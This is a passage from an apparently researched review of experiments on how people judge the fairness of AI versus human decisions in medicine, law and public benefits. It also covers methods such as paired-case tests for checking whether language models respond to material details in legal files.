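The most recent studies in this analysis date from 2023, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of everyday chatbot use. The researchers also compared separate studies from different periods and did not follow people as they became familiar with AI, so part of the decline could come from changes in the questions and machines that researchers chose to study.

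Another large review suggests that people still care about personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues of 163 studies. People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need personalisation. Fraud detection met both conditions, but medical diagnosis did not. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* explains that coders rated how much personalisation each task needed. Comparing attitudes across tasks in this way gives weaker evidence than an experiment that changes what a patient believes.

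Evidence is mixed on whether people who are more familiar with AI trust it more. Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians over AI for diagnosis* (2026) reports that Americans who knew AI tools better were more comfortable with them. But HealthExec's *Why do AI-savvy consumers harbor skepticism toward medical AI?* describes a study of 1,762 US adults in which those who said they knew more about AI were more distrustful. People who already like AI may use it more, and people who call themselves knowledgeable may have read more about its failures, so neither result shows how using a chatbot affects a person's trust.

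In a Chinese survey experiment on family doctor services, *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, greater use of AI reduced people's intention to seek care. The researchers could not conclude that using specialised medical language models weakened this effect, but they warned that their study might have been too small to detect such a difference.

People have become less likely to think AI is incompetent, but many still want a doctor. Most of these studies measured trust or willingness, not whether people fear that AI will overlook their circumstances, so it is unknown whether that fear has also declined.

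### What the fear responds to

The personalised description in study 7 removed resistance without any change in the system's accuracy, and participants could not see whether an unusual symptom affected its advice. The fear therefore does not depend on how a system behaves. The same description could reduce resistance to a scoring formula that used only age and blood pressure, while people could resist a system that took account of every relevant detail if it lacked that description.

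Telling patients that an AI will tailor their care does not always make them more likely to choose it. Robertson and colleagues told some respondents that the AI would use 36 measurements to produce a plan "just for you", which had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.11). Respondents were more likely to choose the AI clinic when it offered a 45-minute interview with a trained counsellor about their lifestyle, values and goals (odds ratio 1.27). The two effects are too close to show that listening matters more than tailoring, but only the interview gave respondents a person to talk to.

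People also judge advice differently when they don't know its source. In an MIT study published in 2025, 300 people read medical answers without knowing whether a doctor or AI had written them. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) reports that they rated the AI's answers as more trustworthy and satisfying, even when those answers were wrong. People may trust advice that could harm them if it isn't labeled as AI, though the label can also make them distrust sound advice.

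## Experiments on the perceived fairness of automated legal and public decisions

Patients can often turn down a medical service, but defendants cannot choose another judge and tenants cannot choose another benefits office. Researchers who study legal and public decisions therefore mostly ask people how fair a procedure is, not whether they would use it. The fairness gap is the difference between how fair people consider a procedure when a human decides and when a machine does. Governments have reason to care about this gap, since research by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair.

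### AI judges with and without a hearing

Chen and colleagues measured the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decision-makers in two experiments with US participants. In September 2020, each of 1,710 people read a story about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version of the story. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision was made. The stories presented both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. Participants then rated their agreement that the procedure was fair on a scale from 1 to 7.

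Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower on average. The gap was somewhat wider for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera, but that difference could be due to chance, so the experiment is not good evidence that people object more when a decision calls for moral judgment. A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. The gap was 0.58 points.

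At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm could also assess his credibility and emotions. People saw some value in this kind of hearing. In the second experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by an average of 0.29 points across human and machine judges. Ratings rose by 0.30 points when the decision-maker used a flowchart that John or anyone else could follow.

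An algorithm that offered both improvements scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting and suggest that it could make AI judges acceptable in cases where a human court would not have held a hearing.

However, this offset comes from comparing an improved algorithm with an unimproved human judge. A hearing raised perceived fairness by 0.36 points for human judges and 0.23 for the algorithm, while a decision that people could follow raised it by 0.34 and 0.26. These differences between the human and algorithm gains could be due to chance, but they give no sign that either improvement narrows the gap when both follow the same procedure.

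### What people think machines leave out

Chen and colleagues also asked participants what they believed about the decision-maker, and used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap each belief explained. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts accounted for 27 per cent, whether it had understood John's perspective for 12 per cent, and whether John would feel he had a good opportunity to make his case for only 2 per cent.

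The question about relevant facts comes closest to uniqueness neglect, so the fear that a machine will miss something seems to matter more here than the wish for a human listener. But a general dislike of machines could produce the same result, as in Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge's study 6. Participants were also guessing how John felt, and might care more about having a voice if they were talking to a computer themselves.

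In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found a similar belief about personnel decisions. In four laboratory experiments and a larger one inside an organisation, people considered these decisions less fair when an algorithm made them. They thought algorithms reduced people to numbers and left out qualitative information and context, so they assumed that an algorithm had used poorer information than a human who reached the same decision.

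In *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, English, Denison and Friedman (2022) asked 2,664 US participants across six experiments to predict what a computer judge would do. In most versions, a bus or taxi company was accused of causing an accident, and the evidence was either witness testimony or the company's large share of the vehicles in the area. Only the testimony concerns the particular accident, since the company's share of vehicles would count against it equally in every accident in the area.

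Participants in all six experiments thought the computer judge was more likely than the human judge to punish the company. In the first four, they also expected both judges to give more weight to testimony than to market share. In the fifth, they still expected this of the human judge but thought the computer would give the two kinds of evidence equal weight.

The sixth experiment traced this change to the pictures in the earlier ones. People who saw a cartoon of the computer judge expected testimony to influence it more than market share would, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. People who read only text expected almost no difference (0.05 points). A cartoon doesn't show how a computer weighs evidence, so the belief that machines ignore the particulars of a case probably rests on little knowledge of such systems.

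### Five versions of a refusal letter

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether a letter that mentions the facts of a case would reassure people who suspect that a machine has overlooked them. The 4,250 participants, all in Germany, were matched to the adult population up to age 69 by age, gender and education. Each participant read three stories. An asylum seeker in Cologne asked to move to a reception centre in Hamburg, where his sister lived. A mother applied for a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre near home. A business psychology graduate applied for a master's degree in psychology.

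All three received a refusal. For some participants, an official called Meyer had signed the letters. For the others, the letters had no signature and stated that the decision was fully automatic. Each participant saw one of five kinds of reasons, which in the asylum seeker's case were as follows:

- **None:** the letter only refused the request.
- **Empty formula:** it added that the refusal was based on the current regulations.
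- **Abstract rule:** it explained that people could move only to join a spouse or minor child, or for a reason of similar importance, such as medical treatment.
- **Counterfactual:** it gave the rule and added that he would have succeeded if his wife or minor child, instead of his sister, had lived in Hamburg.
- **Causal:** it gave the rule and added that no such relative lived in Hamburg and that no other reason of similar weight was apparent.

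Counterfactual and causal reasons are both individualised, meaning they apply the rule to the facts of the case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair each decision was and how appropriately the authorities had treated the applicant. The table shows the two ratings averaged over the three stories.

| Reasons in the letter | Official | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
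| Empty formula | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| Abstract rule | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Counterfactual | 3.98 | 3.76 | 0.22 |
| Causal | 4.04 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

(The paper's appendix appears to swap the machine's counterfactual and causal ratings. The order shown here is the one that fits the differences reported in its text.)

Compared with no reasons, causal reasons added 0.82 points for the official and 1.21 for the machine, so individualised reasons narrowed the gap between a human and a machine that sent the same letter. A machine that gave causal reasons scored higher than an official who only stated the rule. The hearing and the flowchart in Chen and colleagues' experiments did not narrow the gap between human and machine. This may be because the flowchart only let readers work out why John had lost, whereas the German letters stated the reason.

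Henning and Langenbach report that individualised reasons effectively closed the gap for the student and the asylum seeker, because the remaining differences were not statistically significant. This is convincing for the student, where the gap was at most 0.08. But for the asylum seeker it was 0.18 with causal reasons and 0.22 with counterfactual ones, which is not much smaller than the 0.26 with causal reasons in the daycare story, where they say a gap remained.

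The researchers had not predicted that individualised reasons would help machines more, and they did not test why. Ratings were not bunched at the top of the scale, so the official had room to gain more. One plausible explanation is that people assume an official has read the file even if the letter doesn't show it, but do not assume this of a machine. On this account, when the machine's letter mentions that the student earned eight credit points in a required subject instead of ten, it gives people evidence that the file was read, which they already believed of the official. The empty formula added 0.41 points for the official and 0.28 for the machine, which fits this explanation, though the difference could be due to chance.

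The reasons may also have persuaded people that the refusal was correct, which they might have doubted more when a machine issued it. This probably played some part, because the extra benefit of giving reasons when a machine decided was at least as large in ratings of the decision as in ratings of how the authorities treated the applicant.

Even the individualised letters contained little about the individual. The causal letter to the mother stated that the daycare centres she had chosen had no free places. That reason would have applied to any parent who chose the same centres. Yet giving it raised ratings by about 1.5 points compared with giving no reasons, more than any other reason in any of the stories. Participants may have wanted a conclusive reason more than attention to the mother's circumstances.

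### People and machines deciding together

Most public bodies that use AI keep an official involved, at least formally. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 US participants to rate four ways of dividing the work between officials and AI when deciding where to send police patrols, which pupils a school should admit and where to settle refugees. Participants did not learn the outcome of any case, which may be why their ratings were higher than those of the Germans who read refusals.

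| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A person who always analyses the case as well as using the algorithm | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A person who usually relies on the algorithm's analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred a person who used an algorithm but also did their own analysis, partly because they expected this to be more accurate. Beliefs about accuracy did not explain why they ranked the algorithm alone last, since they considered it about as accurate as a person alone. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' analysis, in which beliefs about accuracy explained more of the gap than any other belief, so it is still unclear why machines seem less fair.

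In the third row, an official who usually accepted the algorithm's analysis scored about as well as one who did all the work, which should worry anyone who relies on human oversight. The benefits office could let a model assess every late form, have an officer examine a few of them, and seem as fair as an office where officers read every file. The officer's review would not help the tenant if her file was not one of those examined.

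A smaller, more recent experiment found a similar pattern in law. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, told 264 participants that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants rated the AI's decision significantly less fair, both in procedure and in how it treated people, but they rated the joint decision much like the human one. The fairness gap has apparently persisted since chatbots arrived. The similarity between joint and human decisions is less certain because, if the three groups were equal in size, each had only 88 people, too few to reliably detect a difference as large as the one between human and AI judges in Chen and colleagues' second experiment.

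People's views also depend on what the AI does. Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025), in *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, describe research by Barysė and Sarel in which people found AI more acceptable for gathering information than for choosing or carrying out a decision.

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, studied what happens when a human judge and an AI disagree. In Japan, citizens sit with professional judges and help decide the sentence. In December 2023, the researchers ran two experiments, each with about 1,730 people, who imagined doing this in a murder case. A judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence, or the reverse. Some cases had mitigating circumstances, facts that make an offender less blameworthy. In one, a woman had killed her husband after regular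 domestic violence. In another, a man had killed his terminally ill mother, who wanted to die.

The researchers expected people to side with the judge in these cases, because many doubt that AI can understand mitigating circumstances. They cite an experiment by Yalcin and colleagues in which people trusted an algorithmic judge less in a divorce if one partner had mental health problems. Contrary to the prediction, it made no clear difference whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison, with or without mitigating circumstances. On a scale from 1 for a suspended sentence to 8 for prison, mitigating circumstances lowered the average from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second.

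Watamura and colleagues conclude that people deferred equally to the judge and the AI. However, every group received both recommendations, which always conflicted, so the results would look the same if participants had ignored them. The researchers also excluded about half the participants for failing attention checks. They told all participants that the judge and the AI had the same information about mitigating circumstances, which removed one common reason for distrusting a machine.

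### When people prefer the machine

Some people consider machines fairer than humans, especially when they distrust the humans. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe several such findings. In a study by Marcinkowski and colleagues, students rated an algorithm as fairer and less biased than a university admissions committee. Black participants in Miller and Keiser's study preferred red-light cameras to an officer enforcing traffic rules when shown a picture suggesting that few of their city's police officers were Black. Public employees in Nagtegaal's research judged algorithms fairer than people for simple tasks but less fair for complex ones that are hard to quantify.

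People who have broken a rule may also prefer a machine. In one laboratory game, four players each received 200 points, worth about €7, and the rules required them to put all of their points into a shared project. Anyone who put in less paid a penalty, and could choose whether a computer or a fifth player would impose it. In one version, everyone knew the exact penalty in advance. In another, there were two possible penalties, and the computer picked one at random while the fifth player could choose. Players who had seriously broken the rule preferred the computer when they did not know how severe the penalty would be.

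The players can hardly have valued the computer for attending to their circumstances, since its random draw considered none. Perhaps they expected that a person who saw how little they had contributed would choose the harsher penalty. Players generally rated human and computer penalties as equally fair, but they rated a mild penalty as fairer when a person had chosen it. So people may fear human discretion before a decision and still appreciate it afterwards if the decision favors them.

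### What a fairness rating measures

The game is unusual because its players could lose money. Most participants in the other experiments read about an invented person and had nothing at stake. A person facing prison might care much more about a hearing than someone reading about John Smith, or might care only about the result.

Henning and Langenbach also chose stories in which clear facts led directly to the result, which left out much of what makes real decisions difficult. They say it remains unknown how such reasons would work where officials have discretion or people dispute the outcome. The tenant's case could be disputed, since she and the office might disagree about whether she could have phoned from the ward.

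Perceived fairness still matters, because a public that considers a court unfair may not cooperate with it. In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) asks whether law made by AI could be as legitimate as human law even if the AI copied human legal reasoning perfectly. One reason for doubt that Avery considers is evidence that people see law as less authoritative when machines write it. But surveys can only show how people react now, and a few added sentences can change those reactions considerably.

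Those sentences need not contain any information. The empty formula raised ratings for both the official and the machine, although any authority could include it in any letter. In the university story, it did about as well as individualised reasons when an official had signed. The individualised sentence about the student's credit points also made the supposed machine seem fairer, but it could not have reflected how a machine reached its decision, because the researchers wrote all the letters and no machine decided anything.

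The benefits office could exploit this. The tenant would probably find a refusal fairer if it described her hospital stay, even if the stay played no part in the decision.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Henning and Langenbach tested whether people would notice. An experiment could test this by giving participants the tenant's whole file and separately varying whether the decision took account of the hospital stay and whether the letter mentioned it. If fairness ratings depended mainly on whether the letter mentioned the stay, an office could raise its ratings without reading any more of the file.

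## How to test whether a model responds to case details

A paired-case test compares a model's decisions on two versions of a case that differ in one detail. For example, it can show whether a tenant's hospital stay affected the decision, which a refusal letter alone cannot show. The test measures only how the model responds to the file, not what people expect of the model or think of its letters.

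### Building a pair

The test has five steps:

1. Write a base case in which the correct decision is clear. Suppose the tenant returns her form four days late and gives no reason, so her benefit should end.
2. Change one detail and nothing else, for example by adding a letter showing that she was in hospital for an emergency operation on the due date.
3. Ask experts in the rules whether the change is material, and what the correct decision is for the new version.
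4. Run both versions many times, always separately, so that the model cannot compare them.
5. Compare the decisions.

In the third step, people need to decide which changes matter. If a language model decided, the test would only compare one model with another and could miss any fault they shared. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three people label every pair without knowing which version had been edited, then dropped any kind of change on which the labels agreed less than 75 per cent of the time.

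Changing a detail that should not affect the decision can be as revealing as changing one that should. For example, a letter about a hospital stay in January should not excuse a claimant who missed a form due in March. If adding the letter makes the model continue the benefit, the model is probably reacting to the word "hospital".

### Two scores and why both are needed

Chen, Cai and colleagues use criminal cases in their tests and define a score for each kind of pair. In these scores, f(x) is the decision on the base case, f(x′) is the decision on the altered one, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

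Invariance = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x) = f(x′)], over the n immaterial pairs

Change alignment = (1/m) Σ 1[f(x) ≠ f(x′)], over the m material pairs

Invariance is the share of immaterial pairs on which the decision stays the same, and change alignment is the share of material pairs on which it changes. Either score is easy to maximise alone. A model that ends every tenant's benefit scores 1 on invariance and 0 on change alignment, while one that changes its decision after every edit scores 0 on invariance and 1 on change alignment. Tossing a coin between two decisions scores one half on both. All three average one half, so the average alone cannot distinguish them.

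Change alignment counts any change in the decision, even a change to the wrong one. This matters more when there are more options. A model that picks at random among k equally likely outcomes has an invariance of 1/k and a change alignment of 1 − 1/k, so choosing at random among ten possible sentences would give a change alignment of 0.9. Even with two options, a model would have perfect change alignment if it wrongly ended the benefit of the tenant who was in hospital and wrongly continued it for the tenant with no excuse. The test therefore needs a separate score for whether the new decision is correct. Chen, Cai and colleagues, for example, also check whether the model names exactly the right set of statutes after the change.

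### How much of the change is noise

Models sometimes change their decisions when nothing about the case has changed. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave leading models of the time 500 questions based on real disputes. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked the identical question again, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of each token.

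Some newer systems give much more consistent results. In October 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev* tested five decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Each model compared the same 50 pairs of answers twice. Four made the same choice both times for every pair, and the fifth did so for 96 per cent of the pairs. The pairs were not legal cases, however, and repeating a request does not show what happens when someone words the same facts differently.

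A model may change its decision when a case is reworded, even if the relevant facts stay the same. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1 per cent of the answers, so the result of the gender swap is not by itself evidence of gender bias. The rate of change produced by harmless edits like this paraphrase is the test's noise floor. A detail has a demonstrable effect only if changing it alters decisions more often than that.

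The harmless edits should be about as long as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues had a small model judge whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrasing 5 per cent of the text changed its answers in 6 per cent of cases, and paraphrasing 60 per cent changed them in 14 per cent. Rerunning the same file is not an adequate substitute for harmless edits. When Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier medical study, the edits under test changed answers more than reruns did in 14 of 24 comparisons, but in 12 of those 14 the change was not clearly greater than with paraphrases.

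Testers can check that the method works by including a change that must have an effect. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, which changed the answer 87 per cent of the time in one model and 96 per cent in another. For the tenant, the equivalent would be a form that arrived on time. A paraphrase can accidentally alter the meaning and raise the noise floor, so a detail whose effect does not exceed the floor may still matter a little.

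### A worked example

Suppose the benefits office tests two models, A and B. All the numbers in this example are invented. In the base file the tenant is four days late and gives no reason. The model can end the benefit, continue it or ask for more evidence. The testers write 100 other versions:

- **20 rewordings** of the base file, with the same facts.
- **40 immaterial changes**, such as a different nationality, worse spelling or a hospital stay in January.
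- **40 material changes**. In 30, the file proves a serious illness at the right time, so the benefit should continue. In the other 10, a hospital letter has no dates, so the office should ask for evidence.

Testers run every version of the file ten times and compare each run with a new run of the base file. They also compare 200 pairs of base-file runs.

| Comparison with the base file | Model A | Model B |
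|---|---|---|
| Same file again: decision changes | 1% | 6% |
| Rewording: decision changes | 3% | 26% |
| Immaterial change: decision changes | 4% | 28% |
| Material change: decision changes | 20% | 80% |
| Material change: decision changes to the correct one | 19% | 52% |

Model A has an invariance of 0.96 and a change alignment of 0.20, while model B scores 0.72 and 0.80. An office that tested only invariance would choose A, even though A often treats different cases alike. When a tenant should have kept a benefit or had a chance to send evidence, A ends the benefit about four times in five. B responds much more to case details. Material changes alter its decisions 54 percentage points more often than rewordings do, compared with 17 points for A.

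B is still a poor choice for deciding claims. Rewording alone changes its decision about a quarter of the time, and many of its responses to material changes are wrong, perhaps because it accepts the undated letters as proof. Taking the most common answer from several runs would reduce the variation between reruns but not B's sensitivity to wording. Immaterial changes alter B's decisions barely more often than rewording does, so the table shows no sign that B treats nationality as a reason. But an average over 40 changes could hide an effect of nationality, so the testers should also report each kind of change separately.

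The comparison between A and B is also slightly unfair, because a model that changes its decision easily will tend to do better on change alignment and worse on invariance. A Judge Should Know What Changed deals with this by asking each model for a score and choosing the cut-off between decisions afterwards. The office could ask both models to rate the tenant's excuse from 0 to 100, set cut-offs that gave them equal invariance, and compare their change alignment.

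Chen, Chen and colleagues used this method on seven models that judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With cut-offs that kept invariance at 0.90 or more, the models averaged 0.945 on invariance but only 0.319 on change alignment, which means they were steady but missed most of the changes that mattered. Tests on legal cases are needed to show whether models do the same there.

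### Months, money and the space between cases

Many decisions are amounts, and a model can change an amount in the right direction but by too little. To test this, researchers can run the same case with zero, one, two and three mitigating circumstances and fit a line:

outcome = starting point for this case + b × number of circumstances

Here b is the average change per step. If a guideline takes three months off a sentence for each circumstance and the model takes off only one month, the model's b is a third of what it should be. For an immaterial detail, b should be zero.

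Hu, Xue and colleagues (*LLMs on Trial*, 2025) used a similar equation to look for bias in the prison sentences that 16 models gave in Chinese criminal cases. They changed details such as the defendant's ethnicity or whether the trial was broadcast online, and gave each case its own starting point in the equation so that differences in how serious the crimes were could not distort the result. They used the logarithm of sentence length, which makes b roughly a percentage change. They also measured how often a sentence changed at all, because a model's sentences can be inconsistent without favouring anyone.

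A model's probabilities can reveal effects that a yes-or-no answer hides. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies and asked a model whether the person was a professor or a nurse, its answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. But its probabilities shifted consistently away from "professor" when the biography was changed to describe a woman. The discharge letter might likewise shift a model's probabilities slightly in the tenant's favour, but not enough to save her benefit.

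A model can also compress the differences between cases. Suppose the correct sentences in four cases are 6, 12, 24 and 48 months, and a model gives 17, 19, 23 and 31. Both sets average 22.5 months and rank the cases in the same order, but the model gives the least serious offender nearly three times the correct sentence and the most serious offender about two-thirds of the correct sentence. Testers can measure the compression by dividing the standard deviation of the model's outcomes by that of the correct ones, which gives one third here. They should first average repeated runs of each case, because random variation widens the spread and can hide the compression.

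Testers should compare a model's sentences with outcomes that experts have agreed on, not only with past sentences. In a 1981 study, 208 US judges disagreed widely about identical cases, so some of the variation in real sentences comes from inconsistency between judges. A model whose sentences vary less than the courts' might be overlooking relevant differences between cases, or it might just be more consistent.

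### Combinations and surprises

Some details affect the outcome of a case only in combination. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-5 on a case that other researchers had written for federal judges. A woman injured in a car accident is suing the driver, and the judge must decide which state's law governs her damages. Kansas caps damages for harms such as pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. A court in Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the experiment treats as the state where both people live.

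| Court | Accident in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

Going from the left column to the right removes the cap in Wyoming and imposes it in South Dakota. A tester who averaged the results from the two courts would conclude that the location had no effect, even if the model had applied the law perfectly. The experiment also varied which party was more sympathetic, a detail that should not change the answer in any of the four situations. This made eight versions, and Posner and Saran ran each 25 times.

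Each detail that can take two values doubles the number of versions, so testing every combination of ten details would require 1,024. Testers have to choose the combinations that matter under the rule, such as the length of the tenant's illness and the length of her delay. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) points out that changing one detail at a time can also produce implausible cases. For example, a file might place the tenant in intensive care but still record her daily phone calls to the office.

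All these tests cover only details that someone thought to change. Meehl's formula had a similar limit, since it had no term for a broken leg. Testers could ask welfare advisers and former claimants to each add one fact that would change their own decision. They could also delete one sentence at a time from real files and ask experts about every deletion that changed the result. Deleting sentences can reveal details that nobody would have thought to test, but only if they already appear in a file.

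### Testing whether a model asks

The file may not mention the hospital stay, in which case a good model should ask why the form was late. To test whether a model does this, researchers remove the stay from the file and give that fact to a simulated person, usually another language model, with instructions to reveal it only in answer to a relevant question. Researchers have tested doctors in a similar way, by sending them actors posing as patients.

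*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from 432 Chinese civil judgments. Each case has one complete consultation and one that leaves out facts crucial to the dispute. In a preliminary study, 16 students read about real cases and then described them from memory to a legal assistant. Those without legal training included 68.1 per cent of the key details, compared with 86.6 per cent for law students, so real claimants may well leave out crucial facts.

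Three advanced models pointed out missing information in only 4.2 to 7.3 per cent of incomplete accounts when they were not told to look for gaps. Zhang and colleagues then told ten models to ask questions when needed, and scored two skills separately. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.72 out of 1 for telling complete accounts from incomplete ones. When the instructions required it to ask something, it asked at least one useful question in 74 per cent of the incomplete cases. The test needs to include complete accounts because otherwise a model could do well by questioning everyone, which would delay decisions for tenants whose files are already complete.

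Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how having to ask for information affects a model's accuracy. They gave 15 models, many of them now old, 468 medical cases in two forms. One form showed the model everything at once, while the other showed only basic information and the patient's main complaint, and the model had to request the rest. Accuracy was 12.75 percentage points lower on average when the models had to ask. A test that supplies a complete file can therefore overestimate how well a model would do with a real claimant.

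For scoring, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends separating essential questions from merely useful ones, and recording separately whether the model asked and whether it got an answer. That way, the model isn't penalized if the tenant can't remember when she left hospital. The simulated person can also spoil the test by volunteering the missing fact, which *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) calls a documented problem with simulated patients. One remedy, used in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), is to withhold each fact from the simulator itself until the questioner asks about it.

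Sometimes nobody can supply what is missing, and the model should decline to choose. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models five legal holdings and asked which one a US court had cited a case to support. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a wrong one, so the right answer was "none of these". Six language models picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 per cent of these questions, although they ran with little or no reasoning and might do better with more. The most cautious decision model did so in 30 per cent, but it also declined to choose a holding in 26 per cent of the questions that had a correct one.

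### Where the test can mislead

Experts may disagree about which details are material. In A Judge Should Know What Changed, the researchers padded sentences with phrases that they meant to be harmless, such as "as is well known". In a first batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences, most readers thought 67 per cent had changed the strength of the claim. After the researchers screened out such phrases, the figure fell to 11 per cent, but one of the three readers still thought 32 of the 46 sentences had changed.

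Legal standards cause more of these disputes than rules do. Posner and Saran are not certain that South Dakota's standard requires the law of the state where both people live, so a judge marked wrong in the experiment might have used legitimate discretion. The same detail can also matter in one case but not in another. Hu and colleagues tested whether a defendant's occupation affected sentences, but excluded crimes such as accepting bribes, where occupation can be legally relevant. Testers can reduce the problem by scoring undisputed pairs separately. Where experts are evenly split, neither answer should count as an error.

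Published cases are harder to use because the model may have seen them in training. If it recognises a case, it may repeat the original outcome even after the testers have changed a decisive fact. Testers may then mistake recall for a general failure to distinguish between cases. Demir checked for this with three altered versions of each passage: one with names and citations hidden, one reduced to the cited case's citation, and one with that citation removed. When shown only the citation, the strongest models chose the correct holding about three times in four, compared with one in five for guessing. But hiding the names and citations lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, so the models could recall many of the cases but did not rely much on recall. Testers can largely avoid the problem by using invented cases that have not been published.

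Test cases also tend to be much shorter than real ones. The 8,000 pairs that Chen, Cai and colleagues wrote describe the facts in about 135 Chinese characters on average, compared with 889 in one of their collections of real cases. A changed detail is hard to miss in a short text. In a real file, the tenant's discharge letter might be one page among fifty, so the office should also test its pairs inside complete files, with the letter in different positions.

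## Tests of language models on legal cases

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have twice given language models a case that other researchers wrote for US federal judges. Each case has several versions, which differ in the governing law and in how sympathetic the people involved are. Judges had already decided the same versions, so the experiments show how models and judges respond to the same changes.

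### A war crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had adapted from a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding and abetting war crimes because he had supported an army that attacked civilians. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution also had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

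Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent, an earlier decision by the same tribunal. Some participants received a precedent that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, and others received one that did, which supported reversal. They also varied the defendant's character, which they considered legally irrelevant. He was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.

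They tested 31 federal judges and, in a later study, 91 law students. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, 25 times on each of the four versions. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. (The percentages follow from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.)

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
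| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Across both precedents, the judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 93 per cent of the time and the sympathetic defendant's 56 per cent of the time. Sympathy made no clear difference to GPT-4o (84 and 90 per cent) or to the students (77 per cent for both). Precedent affected both GPT-4o and the students. GPT-4o upheld 98 per cent of convictions when precedent supported them and 76 per cent when it did not, and the students upheld 92 and 60 per cent. The judges upheld fewer convictions when precedent supported them (65 per cent) than when it did not (86 per cent), but with only about eight judges per version, this could be chance.

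Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, meaning that it decides by the legal rule alone. Realists, by contrast, hold that judges also weigh fairness, policy and sympathy. GPT-4o ignored factors that a formalist would ignore, but it often departed from precedent, upholding three-quarters of the convictions that precedent supported reversing. These decisions were not necessarily errors, since the precedent was persuasive and not binding, but it influenced the students more. GPT-4o may lean towards upholding convictions because most real appeals fail. When Posner and Saran repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 of the decisions changed.

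The trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words and the precedents about 37,000, too much for GPT-4o to read along with everything else, so the model summarised them and decided from the summaries. This may have made the precedent easier to follow, since a summary can state the tribunal's holding in one line, but it may also have removed qualifications that a careful judge would have noticed.

Posner and Saran later tested four models that could read the full documents, each at two randomness settings. Sympathy had an effect in four of these eight tests, though in one of them the model was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. It had no effect in any of the tests that used summaries. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising had removed the sympathetic details, but this probably isn't the explanation, because by their own account those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers'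 briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. Gemini 3 Pro, the most advanced of the four, followed precedent and was unaffected by sympathy at both settings.

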